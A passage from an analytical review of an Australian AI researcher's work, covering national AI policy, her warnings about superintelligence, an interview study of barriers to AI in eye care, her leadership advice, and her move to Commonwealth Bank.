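| Governance and policy | Develop and enforce effective rules | Rely mainly on existing laws and regulators; set up an AI Safety Institute |
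| Power and access | Prevent abuse of power and share the benefits | Make spreading the benefits a national goal |
| Responsible AI | Design, develop and deploy it | Publish voluntary guidance for organisations |
| Education | Build training and national capability | Support training and local AI companies |

The plan matches Williams's views most closely on education and sharing benefits, and least on enforcement. In 2024 the government proposed mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk uses of AI, such as testing and human oversight, but the plan did not adopt them. Existing law covers a good deal, since a bank that discriminates unlawfully is liable whether or not it used a model. But it does less to make companies test a system before it harms anyone, and Williams's definition of responsible AI also requires continuous monitoring.

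The government gave the AI Safety Institute A$29.9 million, the same amount that Williams had thought very small in 2018. The institute's job is to test advanced systems and advise regulators, so it could supply some of the evidence that buyers of imported AI lack.

Two months after the plan appeared, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at UNSW, told the National Press Club that Australia was still failing to put safeguards in place. UNSW's *Dangerously unprepared* (2026) reports that he also thought the country was falling behind in using AI. Like Williams, he wants both regulation and investment in research. Charlton wants government purchasing to reflect the lesson of Uber and Google. That would be a practical start on homegrown technology, because a government can choose a local supplier without passing a law.

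### Superintelligence

None of Williams's five groups of risk includes the possibility that people lose control of AI. The closest group, safety, covers mistakes, fakes and exploitation. She took up loss of control in late 2025, after Nobel laureates and celebrities signed a statement against the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The statement, which The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025) dates to October, called for a prohibition until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could proceed safely and strong public support for doing so.

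In an article for The Conversation about the statement, Williams argued that AI should provide "powerful tools to serve humanity". She wrote that people could have medical breakthroughs, scientific discoveries and personalised education without building "an uncontrollable superintelligence". In *Putting the regulatory brakes on the AI superintelligence race*, she warned business leaders that such systems could exceed human control and asked them to consider the case for restraint.

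Williams's tone has changed strikingly since 2019, when she called waiting for more certainty Australia's "highest risk" and urged the country to race. The two positions are compatible if the race is to build and govern useful tools and the limits apply only to superintelligence, but that depends on being able to separate the two. A system that can plan and run its own medical research may need much of the autonomy that makes a superintelligence hard to control, and Williams's own research is about AI agents that act for people.

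Regulators would also need to decide when to apply the brakes. They cannot wait to observe a superintelligence, so they would have to act on an earlier measure, such as the computing power used in training or a model's results on tests of dangerous abilities. The companies closest to building a superintelligence are American and Chinese. Australian law could restrict what they sell in Australia, but stopping them from training one would take action by their own governments.

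## Interviews, advice to organisations and the move to a bank

Much of Williams's recent work examines what stops a clinic or company from using AI, and how its managers should handle the AI they have. It concerns decisions similar in scale to an optometrist's choice about whether to buy software that reads eye scans, for which superintelligence is a remote worry.

### AI in Australian eye care

Age-related macular degeneration (AMD) destroys central vision. Clinicians often miss or misdiagnose it, and its "wet" and "dry" forms need different management. Software could help them read eye scans, but few clinics use it. Nam, Ly and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Stakeholder Perspectives of Implementation Barriers of Artificial Intelligence in Eye Care*. Williams and Herse, who led the trust experiments, are two of the six authors.

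Ly and Herse interviewed 37 people by video between September 2022 and March 2023, for half an hour on average. Each person named the biggest barrier to AI or digital diagnosis for macular disease in Australia, and some named several. Ly and Nam labelled the barriers in the transcripts, agreed on 65 of 72 and settled the rest by discussion. They then sorted them with the Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research, a standard scheme that separates problems with a new tool from problems with its users, their workplace, the wider health system and the process of introducing it. Six barriers came up at least five times:

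| Barrier | Clinicians (12) | Developers (7) | Leaders (10) | Patients (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase and running costs | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Patients' need for human empathy and oversight | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Inaccurate locally, or no help to workflow | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Too little evidence of usefulness | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Over-reliance on AI | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Resistance to change | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

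Nam and colleagues conclude that the four groups have different concerns, and recommend that all of them help to design such systems. The evidence is stronger for some of these differences than for others. Four of the eight patients raised human contact, compared with three of the other 29 people. If the seven mentions had been spread at random, at least four would have come from patients only about 3% of the time. But only three leaders raised over-reliance, and only two developers raised evidence. Leaders and clinicians mentioned over-reliance four times between them, and at least three of those mentions would have come from leaders about 23% of the time by chance. These percentages are rough guides, since the researchers did not pick people at random.

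The team picked the interviewees from their own professional contacts. According to their methods checklist, *Consolidated criteria for reporting qualitative studies (COREQ)*, 106 people never answered the invitation. Those who did were probably keener on AI than most. The team also did not check whether more interviews would have revealed new barriers. Even a perfect sample would show only what people believe is stopping them, and a clinician who blames the price might not use the software even if it were free.

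*Global perspectives of ophthalmologists on artificial intelligence adoption in clinical practice* surveyed 622 eye doctors in 45 countries in 2024 and 2025. Only 7.2% used AI regularly, and about half knew of no specific AI tool. Respondents cited lack of training (20.5%) more often than cost (16.5%). Cost may be the main complaint of people who already know the products, which would explain why it was the main complaint among the Australian clinicians. The Ophthalmologist's *AI in Retina* (2026) reported a study in which eye patients wanted accurate decisions, whoever made them, though they may also want a person to talk to.

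Ly, Herse, Williams and Fiona Stapleton published an earlier paper on AI and AMD in 2025. It apparently drew on the same interviews, so the two papers are not independent evidence. According to Nam and colleagues, the earlier paper described adoption by corporate providers as a strong catalyst because even a few of them could change habits across the profession.

The drug company Roche sells a treatment for wet AMD and would gain from earlier diagnosis. In her UNSW profile, Williams describes working with Roche on a project about barriers to digital diagnosis and lists a 2025 talk at a Roche event on AI in ophthalmology. She does not say whether Roche paid for the interviews. Macular Disease Foundation Australia, a patient charity, named only two UNSW schools as partners in its call for volunteers, *Digital Diagnosis and Artificial Intelligence*, so volunteers would not have learned from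 it about any part Roche played.

### Advice to business leaders

Williams's advice to managers comes from panels, podcasts and UNSW's business magazine, and has much less evidence behind it than the eye-care work.

On a 2022 panel covered in UNSW BusinessThink's *How leaders should weigh up the risks and rewards of AI*, Williams warned that human biases pass into data and then into technology, which spreads them to far more people. She wanted more diverse teams to design AI and businesses to experiment more. They can experiment with synthetic data, meaning artificial records that a model generates. Such data does not generally remove bias, although the article claims that it does. A model that learns from a bank's past loan decisions will reproduce any unfair pattern of refusals unless somebody corrects it. On synthetic data, the article quotes Williams only as saying that companies could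 share it or experiment with it.

At a masterclass the same year, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *Steer it*, she named four risks for leaders to consider: job losses, discrimination, hacking and mass surveillance. She did not include safety, one of the five groups in her essays. She also thought it was too early for new rules, and recommended Australia's eight AI principles as a start, partly because each company could interpret them for itself. This is hard to reconcile with her 2019 view that companies would build responsible AI only if governments provided incentives and legal limits, because a principle hardly limits a company that can interpret it for itself.

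UNSW BusinessThink's *Three steps for leaders to harness AI-powered decision-making*, from 2023, is closer to a programme:

1. Cultivate a curious, data-driven mindset. Williams suggests reviewing data every day and seeking out people who will challenge the analysis.
2. Develop fluency in AI, for example through courses or a mentor.
3. Establish principles and governance. Williams wants leaders to attend ethics training themselves, so that staff see it as more than "a box to check".

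The article mentions one study without giving its title. Williams adds that, according to research, leaders who can use AI outperform both AI alone and leaders who cannot use it. Nothing in the article tests the three steps.

The remark about research is at best half right. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT pooled 106 experiments and found that people did better with AI than without it. On average, though, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, mainly in tasks that involved making decisions. Few of the experiments resemble a chief executive's job, but they don't support a general rule that adding a capable person improves on AI alone.

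Her most useful advice is in a 2023 podcast, UNSW's *The Business of AI (Episode 3)*. She called privacy "first base" because people who distrust an organisation will not give it the data it needs. She also argued that AI decisions should be contestable, so that someone whose loan application an AI has rejected can find out why and check that the data was correct and up to date. She said companies would have to pay for this because it would not happen "organically". Unlike most of the leadership advice, contestability is something an outsider can test, by submitting applications with a known error and seeing whether an applicant can get it fixed.

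In the same conversation she said her Business AI Lab would concentrate on business results and effects on society instead of counting false positives and false negatives. But a false negative is itself an effect on the person wrongly rejected. Her view of the AI race was also changing in the podcast, well before her 2025 article on superintelligence. She thought a pause in AI development was a good idea but probably not realistic.

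### Managing AI agents

Williams's current Australian Research Council project is about managing AI agents, which may act on a bad recommendation before a manager can reject it. She is working on it with David Teece of the University of California, Berkeley, a management scholar known for his work on how firms adapt to change. The UNSW profile lists the project as "Robust Intelligence: Rational Decision-Making under Risk and Uncertainty", which is also the title of her 2016–2018 grant with Gärdenfors and the computer scientist Henri Prade. The title was probably copied by mistake, so the project summary is a better guide to the work.

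In it, Williams and Teece promise a theory-based framework, with practical methods, metrics and tools, for organisations that use generative AI agents. They expect benefits in productivity, competitiveness, innovation and skilled jobs. They do not mention safety or the people an organisation's agents might harm, which is surprising given Williams's definition of responsible AI. The metrics could still cover these. For example, an organisation could count how often an agent takes a step nobody authorised and measure how long staff need to reverse it. The project is in its first year, so it is too early to judge the framework.

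### The job at Commonwealth Bank

According to Williams's UNSW profile, her job also covers CommBank's AI Labs, AI Practice and AI Capability teams, which the bank's announcement did not include in the role. Neither account mentions a power to delay or stop a product, and The Next Web found no public details of whom she reports to. Her stated focus is the societal implications of AI, with no research questions or measures specified. Williams advocates homegrown AI, while CommBank works directly with Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to The Next Web.

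Nine months before Williams's appointment, the bank made a well-known mistake with AI. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs, and linked the cuts to a new AI voice system that it said had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to the national workplace tribunal. In August the bank reversed the cuts, apologised and admitted that the jobs were not redundant. The episode is no evidence about Williams's work, but it does show how little a general ranking can reveal, because the bank came fourth in the world that year in the Evident AI Index, which scores banks on AI maturity.

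The bank's chief executive still expects AI to change staffing. In *The AI future Australia chooses to build*, Comyn (2026) wrote that smaller teams would do some of the work and that some jobs would disappear. He described a $90 million programme to help staff adapt, and warned that companies which cut staff first can weaken themselves. He did not mention the voice system.

### Which tasks suit AI

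In July 2026, Williams spoke about work in Commonwealth Bank's *Research presentation at CommBank highlights the value of “beneficial friction”* (2026). In her view, the best uses of AI give people time for more valuable work. She said AI could take over tasks that need fast data processing, but not those that need a "deeper understanding of the world" or a strong sense of empathy.

The part about understanding was already doubtful when she said it, because AI could do things that fast data processing describes poorly. Two months earlier, The Next Web had described how Anthropic's Mythos model could find "zero-day" flaws, which are unknown to a program's makers, on an industrial scale. To find such a flaw, a system has to work out what a program does and where its makers' assumptions fail. By late 2026 AI systems had also proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades.

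Williams might reply that she meant understanding of the world, and that code and proofs are unusually tidy parts of it, where a machine can check its own answers. A bank employee who suspects that a customer is under pressure from her son to guarantee his loan has to judge people from a few hints. Williams's claim is more plausible if limited to cases like this, but testing it would require comparing AI directly with experienced staff, and the result could change with the next model.

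Whether AI can offer empathy depends on what the word means. In 2023 John Ayers and colleagues asked health professionals to rate written answers to 195 patients' questions from an online forum. They rated 45% of a chatbot's answers as empathetic, compared with 5% of doctors'. So AI can write sympathetically, but one of the eye patients wanted "the person in the room", which better wording does not supply. If Williams meant empathy in that sense, her claim is about what people want from each other, and progress in AI would not refute it.

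The "beneficial friction" in the bank's headline comes from Renée Richardson Gosline of the MIT Sloan School of Management, who presented the idea to more than 1,200 bank employees. It means building in points where people have to stop and test their own assumptions and the AI's recommendation, rather than accept an answer because it is easy. Commonwealth Bank gave no data from her research, but other experiments support the idea. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several versions, such as having people decide before they saw the AI's answer, and found that these reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that goes by user satisfaction would tend to remove them.

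Nam and colleagues similarly recommend that clinicians in eye clinics assess a case themselves before looking at the AI's reading. The simulation by Herse's group suggested that the timing of such prompts also matters.

### Independence

Williams made the best argument for her move to a bank three years earlier, in the UNSW podcast. She said universities are good at building models but often lack the data to improve or stress-test them. A large bank has that data. From inside, she could find out which customers its systems wrongly refuse or flag for fraud and, before the bank launches a product, press for a way to contest those decisions. An academic outside the bank might learn of the problem only after it had harmed people, if at all.

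However, the bank now pays her and controls the data, and it may be least willing to publish the findings that matter most to the public. The best-known example of such a conflict is at Google. Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, left in December 2020 after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google employees. She said Google had fired her, and Google said she had resigned. There is no sign of a similar dispute at Commonwealth Bank, but an employer can also influence research without one if its scientists learn which questions to avoid.

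Williams had ties to the bank before her new job. These included the scholarship money and her seat on Kit's advisory board, and her UNSW profile lists two former doctoral students as bank employees, one of them the head of its social robotics programme. The job makes the relationship much closer, but her earlier advice to business deserves some of the same caution.

The project with Teece could keep some independence from the bank, because it is publicly funded and one of its two leaders works elsewhere. If they use the bank as a case study, readers will need to know who selected the data and whether the bank could block publication. A paper that reported a serious failure at the bank would be strong evidence of independence. Favourable papers would be harder to interpret, because either the bank's AI works well or unfavourable results were not published.
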